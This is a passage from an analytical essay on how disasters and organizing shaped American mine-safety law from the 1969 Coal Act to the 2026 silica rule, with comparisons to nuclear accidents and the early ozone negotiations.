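The British evidence complicated the case for a binding limit. New cases in Britain had fallen from 8.1 per 1,000 miners in 1955 to 1.9 in 1967, although the British standard was voluntary and looser than the one Congress was considering. Some Republicans on the committee cited this when they asked for more flexible enforcement. They also argued that closing a mine for excessive dust made no sense, because dust takes years to harm anyone and so can never be an imminent danger. The majority replied that only complete prevention of the disease was acceptable. Britain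 may have been a poor guide to what American companies would do voluntarily, because the British government owned the country's coal industry.

Federal payments to disabled miners were more controversial. The committee kept them by a vote of 25 to 9, then approved the whole bill by 39 to 4. Four opponents called the payments a first step toward a federal takeover of workers' compensation, which the states had always run. The committee thought it had little choice, since only Pennsylvania paid miners whom the disease had already disabled. It decided to fund the payments from general tax revenue, partly because it would be hard to make employers pay for illness contracted years earlier. Using tax revenue probably made the payments easier for operators to accept.

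David Finnegan, an aide to Hechler, and Gary Sellers, who worked for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, helped draft the law and lobby for it, according to e-WV. Boyle testified in favor of a new law, but Senator Harrison Williams, who led the Senate subcommittee, later said he got little help from Boyle and had to fight him at every turn. In May, Joseph "Jock" Yablonski, a Pennsylvania miner and union official, announced that he would run against Boyle for the union presidency. The black lung strike had encouraged him to run, and his was the first serious challenge to a president of the union in 40 years.

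Henderson argues that large companies with union contracts supported the law because it would burden small competitors, which mostly employed nonunion labor. A second exit or an underground telephone system costs far more per worker in a small mine than in a large one. By Henderson's figures, the number of underground soft-coal mines fell by half between 1969 and 1973, although it had been falling quickly since 1965. He also finds that the shares of three coal companies did about 30 percentage points better during 1969 than the wider stock market would have predicted. Three companies are a small sample, and investors may have had other reasons to buy coal stocks that year. Still, his account helps explain why the operators' opposition was weaker than in 1952. It doesn't explain the benefits, which put no special burden on small mines.

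The Senate passed its bill on October 2, and the House passed its version on October 29 by 389 votes to 4. Both chambers approved a final text in mid-December. Nixon threatened a veto because of the black lung benefits. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, 1,200 miners then went on strike, and Nixon reluctantly signed the bill on December 30, thirteen months after Farmington. In October 1972, he claimed the Act as an achievement in a *Statement About the Black Lung Benefits Program* released in West Virginia, and noted that 273,000 people received benefits.

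Yablonski lost the election to Boyle that December. The night after Nixon signed the Act, gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter. A jury later convicted Boyle of ordering the killings.

### What the Act required

MSHA describes the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, usually called the Coal Act, as the most comprehensive and stringent federal mining law up to that time. Its main provisions were:

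- Federal inspectors had to visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year and every surface mine twice. They no longer needed a state official's agreement to close an area where an owner had failed to correct a violation. Miners could request an inspection themselves.
- Mandatory standards covered the everyday dangers that Congress had left out in 1952. Owners had to support the roof at the working face, and crews using electrical equipment had to test for methane, the explosive gas in coal seams, every 20 minutes. The Interior Secretary could strengthen these standards but not weaken them.
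- Every violation carried a fine, up to $10,000. A willful violation could bring a fine of $25,000 and a year in prison, and a second conviction $50,000 and five years.
- Dust in the air could not exceed 3.0 milligrams per cubic meter at first, and 2.0 after three years. Owners couldn't meet the limit by giving miners respirators. Miners also gained the right to regular chest X-rays.
- The federal government paid benefits to miners totally disabled by black lung and to the widows of those it had killed. For claims filed after 1972, responsibility was to pass to workers' compensation and the coal industry.

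### What the disaster explains and what organization explains

The Farmington explosion best explains the timing of the Coal Act. Congress had let a similar bill die a few weeks before the explosion, and the House committee's report on the new one opens with an account of the 78 deaths. Statistics on roof falls and lung disease had been available for years, but they had not led to a law. The explosion also brought recruits to the black lung campaign, so some of the movement's later achievements depended on the disaster.

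The explosion cannot explain why the law covered so much, including black lung, which had nothing to do with what happened in the No. 9 mine. The West Frankfort explosion of 1951 killed 41 more men than Farmington did, yet it led to a law that dealt almost entirely with major disasters. One important difference in 1969 was the black lung movement. Another was that presidents of both parties had proposed broad bills, whereas miners after Centralia had faced a hostile Congress.

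The movement deserves only part of the credit for the dust limits, because researchers and civil servants had proposed the idea. Johnson's bill already required health standards, and federal health officials recommended the 3.0 limit two months before the strike. The strike then made black lung a national issue while Congress was deciding whether to adopt such a limit and how strict to make it.

The benefits are the clearest result of organizing. Johnson's letter had included no proposal for federal payments to sick miners, and the strikers had demanded compensation from their state. Later events also support this explanation. When the Social Security Administration began rejecting many claims in 1970, local Black Lung Associations trained disabled miners, wives and widows to argue cases and sent delegations to Washington. Congress loosened the eligibility rules in 1972, although no explosion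 had prompted the change. That same year Arnold Miller, a former organizer for the movement, defeated Boyle for the union presidency.

The associations weakened after that. Some leaders took union jobs, and people whose claims succeeded no longer needed the organization. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration tightened the rules again, and the approval rate for initial claims fell to about 3 percent. The movement also left a gap in prevention. Benita Whitman, who had helped miners file claims, later regretted its focus on compensation, because "it's always been cheaper to pay people" than to change the workplace.

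The case fits the claim that a disaster and an organized constituency work together. It also shows that the constituency need not be the official union. If the miners had depended on Boyle, they might have won a safety law in 1969, but probably one without black lung benefits.

### Did the Act save lives?

Deaths fell soon after the Act took effect. In *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981* (1983), Weeks and Fox found no decline in the fatality rate of underground miners from 1950 to 1969 and a significant decline from 1970 to 1980. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulation, credits the law with a rapid 50 percent fall in the coal mining fatality rate. Lewis-Beck and Alford, who had found that the 1941 inspection law saved lives, concluded that the 1969 Act did too. *Evaluating the impacts of the Coal Mine Health and Safety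 Act*, a statistical study of productivity and injuries, also found that the Act lowered the rate of fatal injuries, but its evidence for nonfatal injuries was weaker and less consistent.

Henderson disagrees. He extended the trends of 1940 to 1969 forward to predict what would have happened without the Act, and compared the predictions with the actual rates for underground soft-coal mines:

| Year | Deaths per million hours, predicted | Deaths per million hours, actual | Deaths per million tons, predicted | Deaths per million tons, actual |
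|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 1971 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1972 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 1973 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Deaths per hour fell to less than half the predicted rate by 1973. But deaths per ton, which Henderson thinks is the better measure, stayed close enough to the prediction that the difference could have been chance. The Act made miners spend time on tasks such as testing for gas and spreading rock dust. If those tasks are safer than cutting coal, adding hours of them lowers the death rate per hour without making the cutting safer.

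His objection is reasonable, but it probably explains only part of the fall. Henderson calculates that a ton of coal took 0.18 more hours of labor in 1973 than in 1969. His two death rates for 1973 imply about 0.71 hours per ton, so the extra hours were about a quarter of all hours worked. Even if nobody died during those hours, they would account for roughly half of the gap between the predicted and actual rates, or somewhat more if productivity would otherwise have kept rising. Before 1969, deaths per ton had been falling mainly because each hour of work produced more coal. After 1969 each hour produced less, but deaths per ton still fell, which is hard to explain if mining had become no safer.

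Some of the improvement may have come from the closing of small mines, which had higher death rates than large ones. The Act would still be partly responsible for that improvement, though the closings hurt the people who owned those mines or worked in them.

Inspections seem to have mattered more than fines. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that the stronger inspectorate lowered death and injury rates, while fines had a negligible effect. The fines may have failed because owners paid so little of them. According to Henderson, the government settled for about $7 million of the $44.4 million it assessed between 1970 and May 1974.

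In the early 1970s, black lung affected about a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years, according to *A Scourge Returns*, an article on the disease in Appalachia. The rate then fell sharply, and by the 1990s the disease seemed to be disappearing, but in the early 2000s doctors began to see more severe cases again.

### Hurricane Creek, Scotia and the Mine Act of 1977

On December 30, 1970, exactly a year after Nixon signed the Coal Act, an explosion killed 38 men at the Hurricane Creek mine in Kentucky. The mine had a long record of violations, and critics blamed the government for enforcing the new law slowly and with too few inspectors. The high death rates in Henderson's figures for 1970 are consistent with that criticism.

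The Coal Act also left out miners who did not dig coal. In May 1972 a fire killed 91 people at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho, more than had died at Farmington, but Congress took another five years to bring metal miners under the same law as coal miners. In March 1976 two explosions, two days apart, killed 26 men at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky, including three federal inspectors. Congress passed the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act the following year. When he signed it in November 1977, President Carter (1977) said in *Federal Mine Safety and Health Amendments Act of 1977* that one comprehensive law would protect all the nation's miners for the first time. The Act, which took effect on March 9, 1978, also moved enforcement from the Interior Department to a new agency in the Labor Department, MSHA.

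Mining Monthly reports that the fatality rate across all American mining fell by 82 percent between 1977 and 2011. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that there is no reliable evidence that the 1977 Act caused any of the decline. It says mines were already becoming safer, companies had their own reasons to invest in safety, and the Act may even have slowed progress by replacing cooperation with penalties. A comparison that starts in 1977 can't settle the dispute, because coal mining deaths had been falling since the early 1970s. Weeks and Fox provide a more useful test because they studied changes in enforcement after the law was in place. They found that fatalities rose in the early 1980s, when the government loosened mine safety regulations and the number of inspectors fell.

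## Sago and Upper Big Branch: two later mine disasters, one new law

Congress left the 1977 Act largely alone for almost three decades. In January 2006, 12 miners died after an explosion at the Sago mine, a nonunion coal mine in West Virginia, and Congress passed a new safety law in less than six months. An explosion at Upper Big Branch, another nonunion coal mine in the state, killed 29 in April 2010. This time a bill to strengthen enforcement failed in the House, and Congress has not passed one since. The state, industry, regulator and union were the same in both cases, so comparing them makes it easier to see what else a law depended on.

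### Sago and the MINER Act

The explosion at Sago on January 2, 2006 killed one miner and trapped 12 others. Each man had a breathing device meant to last about an hour, and they had no way to tell anyone on the surface where they were. Rescuers took about 41 hours to reach them, and by then carbon monoxide had killed all but one. For about three hours, the families waiting nearby wrongly believed that 12 men had survived, and national television broadcast the error.

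A fire at the Aracoma Alma mine in West Virginia killed two men later in January, and an explosion at the Darby mine in Kentucky killed five in May. EHS Today's *Congress OKs Mining Reform Bill* reports 33 coal mining deaths between the start of the year and early June, and says they spurred Congress to act.

West Virginia, Kentucky and Illinois tightened their own laws. The Senate HELP Committee, which handles labor law, approved a bill unanimously on May 17. The full Senate passed it a week later without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 381 to 37 on June 7. President George W. Bush signed the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act, or MINER Act, on June 15.

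Its main requirements addressed what had gone wrong at Sago. Every underground coal mine had to keep an up-to-date emergency plan, store extra oxygen, and install wireless communication and tracking equipment within three years. Owners had to report a serious accident within 15 minutes and have two rescue teams that could arrive within an hour. The act also raised fines, to as much as $220,000 for a flagrant violation. According to MSHA's *New Emergency Response Act of 2006*, the act allowed the agency to close a mine temporarily if the owner didn't pay its fines.

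Most of these measures help miners survive after an accident. The Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act (MINER)* criticizes the act for this and says a stronger law would have strictly limited coal dust and banned flammable conveyor belts. Even Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who represented Sago in the House, called the act only a beginning in a speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act of 2006*.

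House Democrats tried to go further in 2007 with a bill that would have raised fines again and made it easier to shut down mines that repeatedly broke the rules. That August, collapses at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah killed six miners and three rescuers. The bill still failed because Bush threatened a veto and too few senators supported it.

### Upper Big Branch and the Byrd bill

Upper Big Branch belonged to Massey Energy, one of the largest coal companies in Appalachia. Investigators concluded that a small methane fire at the mine on April 5, 2010 had set off an explosion of coal dust that the company had allowed to build up. The law had long required mine owners to use rock dust to prevent such explosions, and MSHA had cited the mine more than 500 times in 2009. The disaster therefore resulted from a failure to enforce existing rules, whereas Sago had exposed a lack of emergency equipment.

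The House Education and Labor Committee's *H.R. 5663* (2010) says the explosion showed how hard it was for MSHA to impose tougher sanctions on the most dangerous mines. The 1977 Act let the agency order miners out of dangerous areas in a mine with a "pattern" of serious violations, but companies could delay that step by contesting their citations. The MINER Act unintentionally made the problem worse by raising fines, which gave companies more reason to contest them. By 2010, thousands of cases were waiting at the commission that hears such appeals.

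George Miller, the California Democrat who led the committee, introduced a bill on July 1 and named it after Robert Byrd, a West Virginia senator who had just died. The bill would have made it easier to close mines with a history of violations, limited the use of appeals to delay enforcement, and protected miners who reported hazards. It would also have strengthened the safety law that covers most other American workplaces, which gave employers outside mining a reason to oppose it. All 55 of its cosponsors were Democrats, and the committee approved it by 30 votes to 17.

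The full House never voted on the bill in that form. After Republicans won control of the next House in November, Miller introduced a shorter version that applied only to mines. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, took this as an admission that the wider provisions had little or no chance. With only weeks left in the session, Miller used an expedited procedure that required a two-thirds majority. On December 8, the House voted 214 to 193 in favor, 58 votes short of that threshold. ProPublica's *House Vote 616* shows one Republican in favor and 27 Democrats against.

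The bill's 214 votes would have been enough to pass it under ordinary rules. But according to a news report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, the loss was mostly symbolic because the bill had little chance of passing the Senate before the new Congress began.

| Question | Sago and the other accidents of 2006 | Upper Big Branch, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | 12 deaths at Sago, 7 more at two other mines | 29 deaths in one explosion |
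| Who was organized? | The United Mine Workers, but not at these mines, so it could not stop their production | The same union, also absent from the mine |
| What proposal was ready? | Oxygen, tracking, communications and rescue teams | Closure powers and penalties much like those in the failed 2007 bill |
| What binding rule followed? | The MINER Act | No statute, but several agency rules |
| How fast? | Under six months | Under six months for the first agency rule |

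### Why one bill passed and the other failed

Union strength explains little of the difference. The United Mine Workers represented the miners at neither Sago nor Upper Big Branch, and it was weak nationally in both years. An earlier disaster at a union mine also counts against this explanation. In September 2001, explosions near Brookwood, Alabama killed 13 men, one more than died at Sago, but Congress passed no mine safety law. Few people outside Alabama were paying attention, because the attacks of September 11 had happened 12 days before. In 2006, Congress named a training grant program in the MINER Act after Brookwood and Sago.

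Based on party control alone, one would expect a new law after Upper Big Branch rather than after Sago. Republicans, who were usually less willing to regulate mines, held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2006, when a moderate bill passed. Democrats held all three in 2010, when a strong bill failed. Party still mattered, because the 2010 vote split almost entirely on party lines and a united minority could block most bills in the Senate.

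Opposition from companies fits the outcomes better. The MINER Act's cosponsors included both Republican senators from Kentucky, Mitch McConnell and Jim Bunning, who would probably not have backed it if their state's coal companies had been fighting it. In 2010, employers did fight, and the Associated General Contractors, a construction trade group, opposed even the shorter bill, objecting that it would radically restructure MSHA's relationship with employers and set a precedent for other industries (AGC 2010). Some people also suspected that campaign money played a part. According to MapLight, which tracks political donations, members who voted no had received an average of $2,587 from mining and manufacturing interests and $225 from mining unions. This is weak evidence, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, and $2,587 is a small sum for a congressional campaign.

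The companies' opposition probably depended on what each bill would have required. Oxygen supplies and tracking equipment had a predictable cost, and every competitor had to buy them too. A regulator who can close a mine threatens all of its income, and the threat is greatest for companies with the worst safety records. The MINER Act also increased fines, but a company could contest a fine for years while it kept producing coal. The Byrd bill was aimed at that kind of delay.

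The failed bill of 2007 supports this explanation. It followed the same disasters as the MINER Act, plus Crandall Canyon, but proposed stronger enforcement. Still, three bills are a small sample, and other things differed between 2006 and 2010. In 2006, successive accidents renewed public attention just as Congress was voting. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded 15 days after Upper Big Branch, and the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico dominated the news for months. Miller also spent time on a broad bill that he later had to cut down.

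A stronger union might have changed the result after Upper Big Branch, even though union strength can't explain why Congress passed a law in 2006 but not in 2010. No strike like the one over black lung in 1969 followed the 2010 disaster, so members of Congress could vote against the bill without risking a halt in coal production. The two cases suggest that a disaster can lead to a law without much organized pressure if the affected companies can accept its terms.

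### Enforcement without a new statute

The 1977 Act already allowed MSHA to tighten many of its rules without new legislation. Within weeks of Upper Big Branch, the agency began surprise "impact inspections" of mines with poor safety records. In September 2010 it issued an emergency rule requiring more rock dust in underground coal mines. In 2013 it changed its rules on patterns of violations so that it could act against a dangerous mine before the company's appeals ended. This change achieved part of what the Byrd bill would have done.

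Prosecutors also reached a settlement of about $209 million with Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey in 2011. A grand jury indicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, in 2014. The next year, a trial jury convicted him of conspiring to violate safety standards but acquitted him of more serious charges. The conviction was for a misdemeanor, punishable by at most one year in prison. Prosecutors could seek only the penalties already in the law, which Congress had left unchanged.

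These responses depended on earlier legislation. A country with no mine regulator could not have ordered more rock dust in September 2010, however shocked its public was. The laws that followed Farmington and Scotia made it easier for reformers to win changes after later disasters, even when Congress did nothing.

### How mines change after a disaster nearby

A disaster can also change how other companies run their mines. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied American mines that were near a disaster but did not suffer it. An explosion elsewhere can convince managers that an accident at their own mine would now do them more harm through lawsuits, closures and public anger, even though the mine's coal seam and machinery are unchanged. If their mines then produce less coal per hour and have fewer accidents, comparing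 the two changes shows how much output they give up for safety.

In the second year after a disaster, productivity at mines in the same state was 11 percent lower, and accident rates were 18 to 80 percent lower, depending on the measure. There was some evidence that the mines employed more managers. Inspectors may have watched these mines more closely, or managers may have expected tougher treatment if something went wrong. The deaths may also have frightened managers and workers into taking more care.

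Gowrisankaran and colleagues calculated that the lost output cost 2.51 times as much as the safety gains were worth, using standard estimates of what society should pay to prevent a death or an injury. The result is sensitive to the value placed on a life, and it counts only accidents. The benefits would be larger if slower mining also exposed workers to less dust. An opponent of regulation could cite the result as evidence that mines overreact to disasters, but would need to account for these limits.

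The study measures a short-term response, and fear of the next lawsuit may fade as memories do. A union could provide steadier pressure because its safety committee is at the mine whether or not there has been a disaster.

### Injuries in union and nonunion mines

For decades, research on American coal mines found no sign that unions made them safer. Studies of the 1970s tended to find that union mines reported more injuries. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, suspected that differences in reporting explained much of this result. A miner without a union may hide a strained back for fear of being fired, while a union miner reports it. Any company would find it much harder to hide an amputation or a death.

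Morantz therefore separated injuries by how easily they could go unreported. Her data covered 2,645 underground soft-coal mines from 1993 to 2010. She compared injuries per hour worked in union and nonunion mines, adjusting for size, age, productivity, mining method, location, and past injuries and penalties.

| Type of injury | Difference at union mines |
|---|---|
| Nontraumatic, such as strains that develop over time | 35 percent more |
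| All injuries | 15 percent more |
| Traumatic, such as fractures, burns and amputations | 24 percent fewer |
| Deaths | 65 percent fewer |

The pattern is what one would expect if union mines were safer and also reported more of their minor injuries. The estimate for deaths is imprecise because only 353 miners died in these mines over 18 years. The plausible range is 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths at union mines. A single disaster can affect such a small total. The 29 men killed at Upper Big Branch would make up about a tenth of the 278 deaths at nonunion mines.

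Among the largest quarter of mines, union mines had 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries than nonunion ones, but there was no significant difference among the smaller half. Morantz suggests that a union in a small mine may struggle to maintain an active safety committee. She also found little difference in traumatic injuries before 1999 and a gap of more than 30 percent afterward, so the benefit may have taken decades to appear.

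She could not rule out other explanations. Union miners were older on average, and they may have been better paid and more experienced. Few mines changed their union status, and those that did were often going through other major changes, so she could not learn much by comparing the same mine before and after. Most earlier scholars thought dangerous mines were more likely to unionize, which would mean the true benefit was larger than her estimate. But companies that neglect safety might also be especially good at keeping unions out, which would mean the true benefit was smaller.

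If the effect is real, enforcement is a likely reason. Federal law applied equally to both groups of mines, but the union's safety committees could accompany inspectors, carry out their own inspections and follow a company's appeals. Under the union's main contract, they could also shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases. Nonunion miners had many of the same legal rights but less protection when they used them. If this explanation is right, an organized constituency matters after a rule passes as well as before. The unionized share of mines in the study fell from 18.4 percent in 1993 to 8.9 percent by 2010, so most miners had to rely on inspectors and their employers.

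### The silica rule

Black lung now threatens far more miners than explosions do. An independent panel appointed by West Virginia's governor found signs of it in 17 of the 24 Upper Big Branch victims whose lungs doctors could assess. In August 2026, federal researchers reported that about 32 percent of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia had the disease (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline 2026, *Who Pays the Price?*). In the late 1990s, about 5 percent of long-serving miners nationwide had it.

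The main cause of black lung's return is crystalline silica, a mineral in the sandstone around coal seams. As the thick seams run out, miners cut through more rock to reach thin ones and breathe in more silica, which is much more toxic than coal dust. Miners in their thirties and forties are developing severe black lung.

A rule to reduce silica exposure first appeared on the Labor Department's agenda in 1998, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *MSHA extends enforcement delay on silica rule*. MSHA completed it in April 2024. The rule halved the limit to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. Most other American workers had been covered by that limit since 2016. MSHA estimated that the rule would prevent more than 1,000 deaths and 3,700 illnesses. No explosion or other sudden event prompted it, which shows that a regulator can make a binding rule against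 a slow harm without a new disaster, although this one took 26 years.

Coal companies were due to comply by April 14, 2025. A few days earlier, MSHA paused enforcement, and a federal appeals court suspended the deadlines in a case that industry groups had brought. MSHA's *Silica Enforcement for Metal and Nonmetal and Coal Mines* (2026) confirmed that inspectors were still applying the older, weaker standards a year later. Perkins and colleagues report that the rule was projected to cost the whole coal industry only $8.2 million a year, so cost alone doesn't seem to explain the resistance, at least in coal. But the rule also covers quarries and metal mines, and a trade association for stone, sand and gravel companies was among the challengers.

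On November 10, 2026, MSHA proposed a revised rule. Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026) reports that the limit would stay at 50 micrograms and that the agency says the changes would protect miners better. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of the federal agency for workplace safety outside mining, disagrees in *MSHA Silica Proposal* (2026). He points out that a 21 percent allowance for measurement error would let exposure reach about 60 micrograms before a company broke the rule. Inspectors could also issue citations only from samples they took themselves, and they generally visit a coal mine four times a year. Under the 2024 rule, a company's own samples could have led to a citation.

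The agency has fewer resources to make up for such changes. Perkins and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, describe understaffing and funding cuts at MSHA, mass layoffs at the federal institute that studies black lung, and staff cuts at the commission that hears companies' appeals. They also say bills in Congress to improve black lung benefits lack Republican support.

The United Mine Workers says that most of the proposed changes "pander to the industry". It no longer has enough members to shut down a state's coal production, as miners did in 1969, but it can still sue. The 1977 Act forbids MSHA from replacing a safety standard with one that protects miners less. Former agency officials told Bloomberg Law (*Biden-Era Silica Rule a Steep Test for Trump Deregulatory Push*, 2025) that a weaker silica rule would face a challenge under that clause, and mining unions have said they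 will fight the rollback.

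## Nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and gene splicing

Coal miners worked for the companies that endangered them, so those with a union could stop production. People who live near a nuclear reactor, or who may get skin cancer because of a refrigerant made on another continent, can't do that. They still gained a good deal, including several treaties, which is evidence that binding rules don't require an organized workforce. However, some of the treaties require less than their reputation suggests.

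### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the control room instruments showed it had closed. The operators did not know cooling water was escaping, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

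The public was frightened all the same. About 140,000 people left their homes, according to a comparison of several historical alarms in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

The NRC changed its rules on operator training, equipment and emergency planning. Plants had to report significant events immediately and hold regular drills. The agency also stationed more of its own inspectors at plants, under a program first authorized in 1977, until every plant had at least two. An accident with no known victims had led to many binding rules. Like the mine regulator after Upper Big Branch, the NRC could act quickly because Congress had already given it the power.

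The industry also began to inspect itself. In October 1979 a presidential commission recommended that nuclear companies develop their own standards of excellence. The companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO evaluates plants and shares the results among its members, so executives have to answer to their peers for a badly run plant. The companies had good reason to police each other, because another accident could have turned the public against all of them. INPO sets non-binding standards and works alongside a regulator whose rules are binding.

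The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, to bring governments together to prepare a treaty on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains that governments saw the benefits of a binding agreement but expected the negotiations to take a long time. Instead of a treaty, they settled for advisory guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985. One set covered emergency assistance, and the other covered what a country should tell its neighbors about a release of radioactive material.

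### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government tried to conceal it. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* records that the first reports arrived at around 10 a.m. and that a task force met half an hour later. Sweden temporarily restricted grazing to keep fallout out of milk. The Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure.

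Many parts of Europe restricted farming and hunting. In 2009 the German government was still paying hunters for wild boar too contaminated to sell, according to IEMA's *Lessons from the death zone*.

On May 21, the IAEA's board called for a meeting of government experts. According to the IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met on July 21 and agreed on two draft conventions by August 15. The IAEA's members adopted both on September 26, five months after the explosion.

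The first convention requires a government to notify any country that an accident may physically affect, and to supply information that would help protect people there. The second sets out how a country can request help. A government that receives a request has to say whether it can help, but it doesn't have to help. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. Neither convention regulates how anyone builds or runs a reactor, although the Chernobyl reactor's design was a major cause of the disaster. Governments can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any government could opt out of that provision when it joined. The duties in both conventions are legally binding, but no authority can fine a government for breaking them or order it to comply, as an inspector can with a mine owner.

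The Option Space attributes the speed of the agreement largely to the IAEA. The agency already employed nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties. The Soviet Union was also a member, which mattered because during the Cold War either side might have been reluctant to attend a conference called by the other. The drafters could start from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. The conventions were also easy to accept, because each needed the consent of only three countries to enter into force and required little of a country that had no accident.

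But the IAEA also existed in 1979, so it can't explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not. The main difference was that Chernobyl harmed people in other countries, whose governments had an obvious grievance because nobody had warned them. Those people had no union, but their governments can keep up pressure after the news coverage ends. Sweden had wanted a treaty for years, and after Chernobyl the Soviet Union was too embarrassed to resist one.

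A treaty on the safety of reactors themselves took much longer. Officials had suggested one since the 1960s, but governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It applies to civilian power plants on land and sets general duties, such as maintaining a regulator, but no technical standards. Every three years, each government submits a report for the others to criticize. Three IAEA lawyers, writing in the 2006 volume, argue that this peer review proved its early doubters wrong, citing rising attendance and improvements that governments had made. The lawyers had an interest in the system's success, and it soon faced a severe test. In 2010 Japan reported that it had implemented the convention.

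### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 80,000 people had to leave the area. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl. Hibbs (2015) concludes in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that Japan had not been meeting the Convention on Nuclear Safety's requirements for an independent regulator and safe siting.

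This time governments considered compulsory inspections. Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews mandatory. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, suggested a milder system, with the IAEA reviewing one plant in ten, chosen at random, over about three years. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) describes how the plan weakened over successive drafts. The IAEA dropped the random selection and the numerical target. One draft said countries would "commit" to inviting reviews periodically, but the next said they would be "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them. A Western diplomat told Reuters that as memories of Fukushima faded, countries were becoming less willing to act.

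In September the IAEA's 151 members endorsed a plan of voluntary measures. Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* reports that Germany, France, Switzerland and several others were disappointed. The United States, India, China and Pakistan opposed mandatory outside inspections.

Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have set safety targets for existing reactors as well as new ones. The United States and other countries with older reactors objected that upgrading them would be too expensive or impossible. European governments had for years made owners upgrade their plants, and Hibbs notes that owners there could afford the upgrades because they sold electricity in regulated, monopolistic markets. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted a declaration of principles, which the IAEA (2015) called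 a "political commitment".

Fukushima did much less harm abroad than Chernobyl. About 80 percent of the radioactive material released into the air fell on the Pacific Ocean, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The World Health Organization assessed the added health risk in neighboring countries as negligible, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

That probably weakened the case for a treaty, but comparing Fukushima's voluntary plan only with the two conventions of 1986 is misleading. Those conventions asked governments to warn their neighbors, which is a light obligation. The proposals after Fukushima would have opened plants to compulsory foreign inspection, or made owners rebuild or close old reactors. Governments had resisted that kind of obligation after Chernobyl too, even though the accident harmed other countries. By 2011 the easy agreements already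 existed, and only the demanding ones were left to negotiate. Likewise, the mine safety law that passed after Sago was less demanding than the bill that failed after Upper Big Branch.

Binding rules did follow Fukushima in places where a single authority could impose them. In 2012 Japan created a more independent regulator, which required owners to bring existing reactors up to new standards before restarting them. Governments that had failed to persuade the whole IAEA legislated among themselves through the European Union. In 2014 the EU amended its nuclear safety directive to require member states to carry out peer reviews of their plants at least every six years.

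### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it and can react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. At the time, nobody had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs.

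The Option Space says the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years. This is roughly true of international limits, but in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, and a few other countries adopted similar bans. Regulators acted against a large industry because of a scientific prediction, before anyone had identified a victim or a hole in the ozone layer. Spray cans were the easiest target because other propellants were cheap and many shoppers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. The government still allowed CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, where they had no comparable substitute.

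International talks followed under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which promised cooperation and research but set no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to keep negotiating limits, aiming for a result in 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported the discovery of the "ozone hole", a drop of more than a third in springtime ozone over Antarctica since the 1970s.

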